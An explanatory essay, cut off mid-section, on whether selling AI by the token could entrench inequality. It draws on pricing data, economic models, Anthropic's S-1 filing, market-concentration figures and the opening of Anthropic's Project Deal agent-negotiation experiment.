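# The sale of machine intelligence and the distribution of power and wealth

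## The claim that selling machine intelligence could entrench inequality

Machine intelligence is the ability of AI systems to do cognitive work, such as reasoning, writing, planning or negotiating. People and firms can buy it, and several writers argue that this trade could concentrate wealth and power in a few hands and keep them there. In their account, people who already have money will buy more or better machine intelligence than others and use it to make more money, while everyone else will be paid less for their work. This could happen without anyone breaking the law or seizing a government, and with AI that does what its buyers ask.

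Set out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. Companies sell machine intelligence for money.
2. Buyers who pay more get more of it, or get a better version.
3. Buyers can turn it into further wealth and influence.
4. Ordinary people's labour loses value as machine intelligence spreads.
5. No equalising force, such as taxation, cheap competition or public provision, undoes the result.

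The first premise describes an existing business. Sellers measure AI use, and bill much of it, in tokens, which are small units of text, often a word or part of one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a future in which people buy intelligence on a meter. Producing tokens requires compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run, using its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system.

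Price lists show that better models cost more. *Commodifying Thinking* (2026), an essay by a student at the London School of Economics, cites a price of 50 dollars per million output tokens for Claude Fable, a strong model from the company Anthropic, which is ten times the rate for the weaker Haiku 4.5. But a list price is a rough guide to what the buyer gets. The essay points to a better measure, the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. By this measure, a model that costs a tenth as much per attempt but succeeds a tenth as often is no cheaper, and if the weaker model never succeeds, the buyer cannot get the answer from it at any price.

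The third premise requires rich buyers to profit from their purchases at a higher rate than poor buyers do, because otherwise the purchases wouldn't widen the gap. If the first hundred dollars' worth of machine intelligence provides most of the benefit and the next million dollars' worth adds little, the trade narrows the gap.

In *The Enclosure of the Mind*, Timcke argues from a Marxian standpoint that lawyers, accountants and engineers long kept their bargaining power because employers could not separate the expertise from the person who had it. AI lets a firm rent expertise instead of hiring people who have it, so owners gain access to skill without workers gaining access to capital. Timcke thinks that even a partly successful technology would shift the balance of power toward owners, since a firm that once needed a large staff of analysts might need only a model and a few supervisors.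 He describes a direction of investment but does not measure how far it has gone.

The fifth premise is the hardest to establish because it is a negative claim about the whole future. The blog essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives one reason to believe it. Modern democracies redistribute partly out of self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy. If the economy could stay strong without workers, that motive would weaken. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* emphasizes this point. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can.) Its author, who later reworked the essay for a series called *The Intelligence Curse*, complains that many readers took inequality between people to be the main concern, when the larger worry was that society would have less reason to care about humans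 at all.

### What follows if the premises hold, and if one fails

Suppose one household owns 1,000,000 dollars and another owns 10,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. Both earn a 5 per cent annual return and save 20,000 dollars a year from wages. After one year they own 1,070,000 and 30,500 dollars, and the ratio has fallen to about 35 to 1. Without the wages, it would stay at 100 to 1. If, still without wages, the richer household earned 8 per cent because it could afford better machine intelligence, while the poorer one still earned 5, the ratio would reach about 202 to 1 after 25 years.

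The case without wages resembles the outcome in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where the economy may grow enormously while the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed, and people who entered the transition without capital never catch up. The essay allows that inequality may first widen sharply as shares in AI companies soar. The household figures leave out spending, taxes, bad luck and disputes among heirs, all of which break up real fortunes. The fifth premise assumes that these will not be enough to keep inequality from becoming entrenched.

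So the argument gives two reasons why inequality could become entrenched: the rich can buy more and better machine intelligence, and everyone else can no longer sell their labour. Because there are two reasons, a weaker version of the argument tends to hold even if one premise fails. If machine intelligence becomes so cheap and plentiful that a market trader can use as much of it, and as good, as a bank, nobody gains by outspending anyone else. But wages can still fall, and the owners of land, factories and data centres still grow richer relative to people who own nothing. Much the same is true if buyers cannot turn machine intelligence into wealth, and the better version is only a luxury, like a better hotel room.

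If labour keeps its value, people who buy a lot of machine intelligence may still become richer and more powerful than others, but wage earners could still save from their income and refuse to work. Such a society would be more unequal than today's but still able to correct itself. If companies stop selling machine intelligence, the effect on inequality depends on what they do instead. Giving it to everyone for free would stop people from gaining an advantage by buying more of it, while keeping it for the companies' own use would make inequality worse.

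Only the fifth premise supports both routes. Where taxes or broad ownership work, inequality rises and later falls, so it does not become entrenched, though the years in between may be hard.

### Commodification and commoditisation

Writers often confuse commodification with commoditisation, but they are different events in the market for machine intelligence. Commodification turns something into a good that people buy and sell. Commoditisation makes competing versions of a good interchangeable, so that sellers compete on price. For example, parents commodify childcare when they hire a babysitter instead of relying on a grandmother who does it for free. They don't commoditise it, because a sitter they trust can charge more. Childcare would be commoditised only if sitters were so alike that parents chose by price alone.

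Timcke argues that capitalism has turned land, labour and information into commodities, and that access to organised cognitive capacity is now becoming one too. He treats the appearance of token-price indices as a sign of this, since benchmarks generally come after a market has commodified a resource.

Commoditisation would weaken part of the inequality argument. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the textbook rule that the price of a commodity approaches the cost of producing one more unit, which for AI is the cost of the compute needed to answer one more request. Distillation, which trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, lets rivals come close to the leaders' performance, and competition then pushes prices down towards the cost of compute. The leading laboratories would have to improve constantly to keep their customers. In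 such a market, sellers would earn less, and poor buyers would get the same quality as rich ones.

Quality is only half of the second premise, however. A uniform price per token still leaves one customer free to buy a million times as many tokens as another. Rao, in *Commodity Intelligence*, makes the general point with gold, which is a commodity although most people in the world own little or none of it. (He writes "commodification" where the stricter word would be commoditisation.)

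Asia Times' *Token inequality* (2026) questions whether AI is spreading the way earlier technologies did. The BlackBerry, e-mail and broadband all began as office privileges and later spread to ordinary households. In its account, AI companies instead started with generous free tiers and are now letting access become more unequal. The historical part of the comparison is weaker than it looks, because it picks technologies that did spread, and many luxuries, such as private jets, never have.

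### Why the argument needs no takeover and no disobedient machine

Much writing about advanced AI concerns someone or something taking charge of the world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called this outcome a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation. The definition is deliberately broad and covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

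Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 17* (2015) summarises chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for an online reading group. The chapter considers a multipolar world, in which no single agent takes over. Bostrom supposes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under light regulation and with strong protection of property. Human wages then settle at around the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Capital, including the AI, earns all the income. Its owners become very wealthy, and people who own none depend on charity or redistribution.

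The fourth premise already appears there in full. The argument about selling machine intelligence adds an earlier stage, in which people still work and compete, and those who can pay for stronger AI pull ahead of those who can't.

Bostrom's result depends on his assumptions, and the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Grace quotes, rejects the central one. Cowen expects machines to keep complementing human work. In his example, a doctor turns out to be mostly a therapist, a friend and a motivational coach, and patients who have become rich by working with smart machines will pay well for that. Grace replies that once a machine can do everything a human can, it is hard to see how the human could earn more than the machine costs to run. The two may be describing different periods. Cowen's future is also very unequal, with a wealthy class at the top and a large number of what he calls personal servants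 below it. He disputes that wages will collapse, but his objection doesn't address some people buying more machine intelligence than others.

In the multipolar scenario, humanity survives and the machines obey. Their obedience strengthens the argument, since an AI that ignored its buyer's instructions would be a poor investment. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI can do political damage without malign actors or a malfunction, because it only has to amplify the existing concentration of capital. Butterick is a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI, so he is not neutral, but his main example is an old one, taken from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was very productive but so expensive that only well-funded growers could buy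 it. Because the machine worked well, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

The harvester is an imperfect parallel for AI. A small grower could not buy a tenth of a harvester, but a small firm can buy ten dollars' worth of tokens. The parallel therefore fits the companies that must build data centres better than it fits their customers. Applying it to customers would require showing that firms buying only small amounts of machine intelligence are at a real disadvantage.

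The opposite worry is that too few people will be able to buy strong AI. Under concentrated control, a few firms or governments decide who may use the strongest AI and for what. Bostrom lists avoiding extreme inequality among the possible benefits of a singleton, because one that people set up in advance might share the gains more fairly than an elite group that had won a decisive technological lead. But he also warns that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run state today loses ground to its rivals, loses people to emigration and has better-run neighbours to copy. None of these checks would operate on a bad singleton. A handful of AI companies is far from being a singleton, but such checks presumably weaken as the number of independent suppliers falls. People who fear that outcome have a reason to want strong AI on open sale, which the five premises treat as the source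 of the trouble.

### The idea in surveys of AI risk

Concern about AI and inequality was well established before AI was commonly sold by the token. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) named power and inequality as one of five areas in which AI could affect the far future, meaning roughly a century ahead and beyond. It described a sudden and a gradual way for a small group to gain control. In the sudden case, one group builds AI far more powerful than anyone else's and uses it to dominate the world, much as Spanish conquerors used better technology to help them dominate the Americas. In the gradual case, automation spreads until people can hardly earn income from their labour. The labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, falls to near zero, and control passes to the minority who own most of the capital and the AI systems.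 The five premises describe a version of the gradual case.

Clarke and Whittlestone did not claim to know whether AI would increase or reduce inequality. They thought faster growth could reduce poverty and AI might help to identify sources of inequality. They also reported that literature on how AI could bring about a lasting reduction in inequality was particularly difficult to find. That may reflect the interests of people who write about the long-term effects of AI as much as the prospects for such a reduction.

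*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, a handbook chapter by the same two researchers (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022), describes a feedback loop among the companies that make AI. Those with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and research talent, so they build the best products and win still more of the market. Whittlestone and Clarke judged it plausible that benefits and harms would be distributed very unequally "absent major institutional reform", which is close to the fifth premise. The chapter is vaguer about customers. It warns of self-reinforcing loops in which the rich keep reaping the benefits and the poor lack access to them, but it doesn't explain how buying a stronger model would start such a loop.

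*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a standard catalogue, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents into 24 subdomains. One of these, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", covers the concentration of power and resources in groups that own powerful AI systems or have access to them, so it includes buyers as well as owners. Job losses and worse employment have a separate subdomain, and so does the economic devaluation of human effort. All three subdomains belong to a wider domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which more than three quarters of the documents discuss.

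How often authors mention a risk does not show how likely or serious it is, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository captures neither. It also does not capture interactions between risks. This is a considerable gap for this argument, because the five premises mostly concern how risks interact. Poorer people find it far harder to make up for unequal access to machine intelligence if their wages are falling at the same time.

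## How machine intelligence is sold and who controls the supply

Firms that build AI into their own software usually buy it through an API, which lets their programs send requests to another company's model and get answers back. The buyer doesn't need to train a model or run a data centre. The seller charges for each request according to the number of tokens processed.

### From prompt to bill

Suppose a law firm's software sends a model a contract of 20,000 tokens and asks whether one clause is enforceable. The seller counts the contract and the question as prompt tokens, or input. The model may then work through the problem in reasoning tokens before it writes its answer in completion tokens, or output. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that sellers quote a price per million tokens of each kind and add up the charges. Output costs more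 than input because a model reads a prompt in a single pass but generates its answer step by step. For the median model in their data, output cost three times as much as input.

At invented but ordinary prices of 5 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output or reasoning tokens, the contract costs 10 cents to read. If the model uses 9,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer, that adds 15 cents, so the firm pays 25 cents, more than half of it for reasoning. A second question about the same contract would cost less, because sellers deeply discount cached tokens, which the system has already processed and stored.

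The firm can change the bill by choosing another model or by letting the same model reason for longer. The choice of model makes a large difference. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports input prices between 1 cent and 150 dollars per million tokens in a dataset that runs from 2020 to early 2026.

Individuals more often pay a fixed monthly subscription, which typically allows use up to a cap. The seller still pays for the compute behind every token, and the cap stops a few heavy users from costing the seller more than they pay.

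### Why sellers offer several versions

Sellers would have a reason to offer several versions of a model even if better models cost no more to run. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) models a single seller that doesn't know how much an accurate answer is worth to each customer, though the customers do. Extra tokens make answers more accurate, with diminishing returns. The seller would like to charge each customer the full value of the service, but a customer with valuable work can choose the cheaper plan meant for ordinary work.

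An example with made-up numbers shows what the seller can do about this. A bank would pay 100 dollars for a strong model and 60 for a weak one. A student would pay 50 and 40. Running either model costs nothing. If the seller offers only the strong model, it can earn at most 100 dollars, by charging the bank 100 or both customers 50. If it adds the weak model at 40 dollars, it can charge 80 for the strong one before the bank would do better with the weak one, and earn 120 in total. If the seller then makes the weak model worse, so that it is worth only 35 dollars to the bank and 30 to the student, it can charge 30 for the weak model and 95 for the strong one, and earn 125. The student gets a worse product even though the better one would have cost the seller nothing.

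Bergemann and colleagues work out how large this distortion is. With two types of customer, and unless the seller can charge both of them full value, the high-value customer gets the efficient amount of compute. The low-value customer gets the amount that would be efficient if its value were not w_L but

φ(w_L) = w_L − (f_H / f_L)(w_H − w_L),

where w_H and w_L are the values the two types place on an accurate answer and f_H and f_L are their shares of all customers. If the values are 10 and 8 and the two types are equally common, the seller treats the low-value customer as if its value were 6. If high-value customers are four times as common, the figure drops to zero, and the seller doesn't serve the others at all.

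This means the second premise, that buyers who pay more get more or better machine intelligence, rests on the seller's interest as well as its costs. But the result depends on monopoly, since a rival could win the student by offering a better cheap model. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, a revision dated March 2026, adds competition from open-weight models and finds that it changes both which customers the seller serves and how much compute they get. It also matches parts of the theory, such as token budgets and plans with a minimum or maximum spend, to what Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub sell. This doesn't prove that these companies weaken their cheap models on purpose, since small models are cheaper to run.

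According to TSE Reflect's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a summary of this research for general readers, large customers often pay less per token than small ones, although they spend more in total.

### Altman's meter

In March 2026, at the investment company BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's business, and probably that of every other model provider, would come down to selling tokens (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He compared intelligence to electricity or water, which people buy on a meter and use for whatever they want. He said some customers would pay less for a model that runs only when they need it, while others would spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions, on a single valuable problem.

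He went on to say that if compute is scarce, either OpenAI cannot meet the demand, or the price gets very high and "it kind of goes to rich people", or society decides centrally which uses deserve the limited supply. He thinks such central decisions almost always go badly, and he would rather "flood the market".

Altman was speaking to people who finance infrastructure, and his warning was also an argument for building more of it. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, notes that the interviewer sits on OpenAI's board, and that OpenAI had just backed out of a planned data-centre expansion in Texas because of financing problems. Altman took the slogan for his goal, "too cheap to meter", from the energy industry, and admitted that it "didn't quite work" there.

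Even if machine intelligence were plentiful, a customer who can spend a billion dollars on one problem could still buy far more of it than one with a hundred dollars.

### How far prices have fallen

The best public evidence on prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. Demirer and colleagues collected its prices from July 2023 to December 2025 and matched them with an index of model quality that combines eight standard tests. They then tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of quality. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

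They also found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same quality score. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, and by late 2025 at least ten companies were offering each of 14 such models. A closed model is available only from its creator or from companies under contract with the creator, and these almost always charge the same price. Closed models also tend to stay at their launch price. Weighted by use, fewer than 1 per cent of closed-model prices changed in a given week, compared with more than 10 per cent of open-weight prices.

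Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat the thousandfold fall and the 90 per cent discount in a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), which uses OECD data, also reports that models are getting better and cheaper. It counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

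The main weakness of the OpenRouter data is that the marketplace is small and its customers are unusual. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put its share of the market for running language models at just under 1 per cent. Its users are mostly app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. This affects claims about which models are popular more than it affects the price data, which OpenRouter takes directly from the sellers.

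Du finds that prices have fallen unevenly. He sorts models into an economy tier below 50 cents per million input tokens, a middle tier up to 5 dollars and a flagship tier above that, and fits an exponential curve to the prices in each. Economy prices halve every 1.10 years and middle prices every 1.55 years. The estimate for flagships is 3.59 years, but the curve explains only about 3 per cent of the variation, so there is hardly any trend. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

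The contrast is probably real but smaller than it looks. Du defines the tiers by price, so a model that drops below 5 dollars no longer counts as a flagship, and the flagship tier stays expensive. He lists GPT-4 as a flagship but also starts the middle tier's price fall with it, from 30 dollars in 2023 to 2 dollars for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The other two curves don't fit closely either, explaining about 19 and 31 per cent of the variation.

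The premium for reasoning also varied widely around its average. The four quarterly figures behind that average were 83, 19, 0.5 and 23 times the price of other models. The 0.5 is from early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model at 55 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost 15 dollars. Du concludes that the premium reflects market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at 55 cents if it were inherently expensive to provide. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit. The premium also rose to 23 times the next quarter, so one cheap rival had not ended it.

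### Price per token and cost per task

The cost of finished work depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as its chance of success. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens on a task, the task costs 50 per cent more. The thousandfold fall is an especially incomplete measure of this cost because Demirer and colleagues measured it in the price of input tokens. It shows how much cheaper it has become to have a model of a given quality read a page, but does not account for how much the model then reasons and writes.

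At the BlackRock summit, Altman said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen by a factor of about 1,000 between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, released roughly 16 months later. He didn't name the problem or explain the measurement, and he wasn't sure of the dates. This is a seller's claim about its own product, but because it measures cost per answer rather than per token, it suggests that newer models' use of more tokens hasn't cancelled out the fall in token prices.

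A given task can get cheaper while customers' bills grow, because customers move on to harder tasks and better models. On OpenRouter, the average price paid stayed fairly steady through 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the quality score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44, as customers mostly used the savings to buy better models.

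In December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored above 0.7. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, and people who wanted translations used models that averaged 0.32. So for much everyday work, a richer customer gains little by paying for the top model, and any advantage from paying more must come from harder tasks.

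Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1 per cent change in price. They compared companies that offered the same open-weight model on the same day and found an elasticity of −1.11, so a company that cut its price by 1 per cent sold about 1.1 per cent more tokens. Some of those customers came from other companies selling the same model, and OpenRouter's software, which often picks the seller, takes price into account. The response of the whole market must therefore be weaker. They infer from this that a price cut would not increase total spending in the short run.

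Spending has grown fast over a longer period. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention rate was about 900 per cent in September 2026. For every 100 dollars its customers had spent a year earlier, the same customers were now spending about 900, even counting those who had cut back or left. The two findings are compatible because a firm won't redesign its work when tokens get slightly cheaper in one week, but it may do so over a year in which models become both cheaper and much better.

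### Are the models interchangeable yet?

Commoditisation has gone furthest among open-weight models. Several companies sell access to the same model and change their prices often. Prices still differ more than one would expect for an identical product, partly because faster services tend to charge more.

Closed models are further from being commodities. Many customers still choose them over open-weight models that have the same quality scores and cost a tenth as much. The open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, but was back at 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the scores don't capture real differences in ability, or that customers worry about privacy, reputation and support.

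When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models hardly fell. Customers treated the new model as a substitute for the old one, but not for competitors' models. In data from Microsoft's cloud service, about half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most firms that used several still gave more than 90 per cent of their business to one.

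But customers do switch when a much better or cheaper model comes along. None of the ten most popular models on the OpenRouter marketplace in December 2025 had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in the year. Turnover is probably higher on OpenRouter than in the wider market, because OpenRouter exists to make switching easy.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. Du calculates that the HHI for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. That is roughly the change from two equal companies to five. The top four companies still had 81 per cent of the market.

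Du calls the new level moderately concentrated, using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. American regulators lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. Customers may also have less choice for a particular job than the overall figure suggests. On OpenRouter, the HHI was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation.

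The lack of a standard product is also a problem for the token-price indices that Timcke took as a sign of commodification, because an index needs something standard to price. So does a futures contract, in which two parties agree today on the price of a later delivery. Oil traders can specify a grade of crude, but tokens from a small model and a flagship model have little in common. Du adds that customers can't store or resell tokens. Compute would be easier to trade this way, because an hour on a particular chip is much the same whoever owns it.

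Older levels of ability are well on the way to becoming commodities, but the best current models are not. Customers with small budgets benefit because they can now pay almost nothing for what was the best available in 2023, though they still don't get what the richest customers use today.

### Fixed costs and what Anthropic's accounts reveal

Competition has brought prices down so far, but it may not last. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* examines the forces that could leave the market with few sellers. The most familiar is the fixed cost of training, which a company pays once per model, however many customers it has. If training costs $1 billion and running the model costs $1 per million tokens, a company that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million. A rival that sells a tenth as many has an average cost of $11 per million. The larger company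 can make a profit at a price that would ruin the smaller one.

Some developers have trained models for much less. Du compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost 340 million dollars to train, with DeepSeek-V3, which cost 5.4 million. He attributes the 63-fold gap to DeepSeek's more efficient design, because Chinese and American developers pay about the same for each unit of computation. But GPT-4.5 used about 115 times as much computation, and the two models are not equivalent. The comparison shows that a company can enter the market cheaply, but not that it can reach the frontier cheaply.

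Anthropic's accounts give a rare view of these costs. On 26 October 2026 the company published its S-1, the prospectus American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The figures below come from reports on the filing by the Indian Express and by the Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
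| Compute and infrastructure costs | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Those costs as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record that increase as a loss. The operating loss is a better guide to the business, although Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter.

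These figures suggest that Anthropic isn't selling a commodity at cost. Its revenue exceeded its compute bill by more than 7 billion dollars in six months, and that bill covers both training new models and running existing ones for customers. If competition had pushed prices down to the cost of answering one more request, Anthropic could not have paid for training out of sales, let alone had so much left for staff and everything else. High margins may attract rivals and shrink, but they hadn't done so by mid-2026.

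The filing also shows that Anthropic's customers buy very unequal amounts. Nearly 12,000 of them spend at least 100,000 dollars a year, and about 250 of those spend at least 10 million. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), the larger group includes more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Large firms buy more of most things, so this alone doesn't show that they gain an unfair advantage.

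### Who owns the compute

Anthropic depends on a few much larger companies for its computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and offer competing AI products, the Hindustan Times reports. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic. When a firm buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon can therefore earn money as the reseller, the supplier of the computers and a shareholder.

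Operating at several stages of production in this way is called vertical integration. It can make a service cheaper and more reliable. But a company short of chips may supply its own models first, or charge a rival more for compute the rival needs. Buying from three competing suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, but a small developer that relies on one of them has less.

OpenAI's position is similar. Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia, which both sell it computing power or chips, were among the strategic partners in its 110 billion dollar funding round in early 2026. OpenAI is also developing its own chip for running models. At the BlackRock summit, Altman predicted that the scientific principles behind AI would become common knowledge, simple enough to fit on a T-shirt, and that companies would differ most in how much infrastructure they have. If he is right, knowing how to build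 a strong model will be worth much less than owning the infrastructure to train and run it.

Developers also have to reserve compute years ahead. The Indian Express cites a *New York Times* tally of agreements by Anthropic worth up to 807 billion dollars over the coming decade, though some are conditional and the final bill may be lower. Spread evenly, that would be about 80 billion dollars a year, compared with annualized revenue of about 46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Few newcomers could commit to that much spending. The agreements are also risky for Anthropic, which will owe much of the money even if demand falls short of expectations.

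Selling shares in Anthropic to the public won't necessarily spread control of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of shares. The founders and employees together could also overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Investors would share in the profits but have little say in what the company sells or to whom.

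### Whether open-weight models can keep up

Data could help the leading sellers pull further ahead. A company with many customers sees which requests its model handles badly and can use this to train the next version, which attracts more customers. If this loop were strong, early leaders would be hard to dislodge, but OpenAI lost about half its market share in three years by Du's count, and xAI took a large part of OpenRouter's business within weeks of releasing a cheap programming model in August 2025. The loop may still protect the leaders as a group. The number of companies selling closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers grew to 75.

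Open-weight models are the main check on that group. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. Such a short lag limits what closed sellers can charge, because a customer who finds a frontier model too expensive can wait until an open-weight model can do the same job, then choose among competing hosts.

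This protection has limits. A lag in months doesn't measure the difference in ability, and if progress speeds up, models four months apart will differ by more. Customers' reluctance to switch to open-weight models at a tenth of the price also suggests that the practical gap is wider than test scores imply. Open-weight models depend on developers who pay to train them and then choose to give them away, and a developer can stop doing so. The comparison also covers only closed models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that a company keeps for its own use.

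The main reason the four-month lag might not last is that AI may speed up its makers' own research. A company with the strongest model can use it to design experiments and write code for the next one before any customer or rival has access. If each model shortens the time needed to build its successor, a small lead could grow. Distillation would then help followers less, because the leader would have moved further ahead by the time they had copied a model.

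Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its growing use of AI to accelerate its research may improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that this acceleration is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. But this is a commentator's reading of a legal document, and companies have reasons to tell investors an exciting story. If several companies succeeded at once, the result would not be a monopoly, since they could keep pace with one another while leaving everyone else behind. Each company that succeeded would still have to divide its compute between customers and its own research, and the faster the research went, the more progress it would give up for each token it sold.

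## What buyers of stronger AI gain over buyers of weaker AI

According to the third premise, buyers can turn machine intelligence into further wealth and influence. Whether others lose as a result depends on how the buyers use it. For example, a strong model can help a patient understand a scan and find the right treatment, or teach a student calculus, without making anyone else sicker or less knowledgeable.

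In bargaining, lawsuits, lobbying and trading, one side's gain is largely the other's loss. A landlord whose legal model is stronger than the tenant's has a positional advantage, which comes from having more than a rival, whatever the absolute amount. One of them still loses the case even if both get a better model.

Some uses harm other people only in certain circumstances. The student who learned calculus may later compete for a limited number of university places, and her better tutor would then help her take a place from someone else. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) imagines AI agents that act on a person's behalf, managing their calendar and negotiating with the government over benefits. Managing a calendar harms nobody. A successful benefit claim also harms nobody if the law grants the benefit to everyone who qualifies, but it might leave less for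 others if officials have a fixed sum to share out.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. Someone with many agents has something like a workforce to direct, not just a better tool, and agents can negotiate and bid against one another directly, at machine speed. But they think agents could narrow existing gaps as well as widen them, because consumers' agents could compare prices and flag deceptive offers.

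### What ten times the spending buys

Economists often describe a contest between two otherwise equal sides with a simple formula:

chance of winning = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here x is the amount of machine intelligence one side uses, y is the amount the other side uses, and r measures how strongly the result depends on the difference. If r is 0, spending has no effect and each side wins half the time.

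| The richer side buys | Its chance of winning at r = 1 | Its chance of winning at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 67% | 55% |
| Ten times as much | 91% | 67% |
| A hundred times as much | 99% | 80% |

If the price of machine intelligence falls by 90 per cent and each side keeps spending the same amount, each gets ten times as much as before. Both x and y are multiplied by ten, which cancels out, so the odds don't change. Cheaper AI alone therefore does not equalise a contest, but diminishing returns do, because when r is low, even a very large advantage in spending improves the odds only moderately.

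Lower prices may not save the two sides any money. If the prize is worth 100 dollars to each side and r is 1, each does best by spending 25 dollars when the other does the same, whatever the price per token. The richer side has an advantage if the poorer side can't afford the 25 dollars, or if the richer side has more at stake, as a company does when one customer's lawsuit could set a precedent for thousands of others.

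People who previously had no help are an important exception, because in the formula a side with nothing always loses to a side with something. A tenant who could never pay for legal advice gains a great deal from the first model she can afford, even if the landlord's model gets cheaper too.

Estimates of r in practice are mostly guesswork, and it surely differs between contests. A trading firm that acts on news a moment before its rivals may take most of the profit, so a small lead can be decisive. In a lawsuit with clear facts, extra research soon stops helping. According to research that Sharp and colleagues review, using more agents at once can improve performance, especially on harder tasks, but when the agents are very alike, their work overlaps and returns may diminish steeply. A rich buyer who runs a thousand copies of one model may therefore gain less than one would expect from the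 number of copies.

### Project Deal

The best-known experiment on unequal agents took place at Anthropic's San Francisco office in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes how 69 employees volunteered to let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system, and they closed deals without asking a human to approve them.

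Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know this. They exchanged goods only for the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, that agents had made in one of the all-Opus markets.

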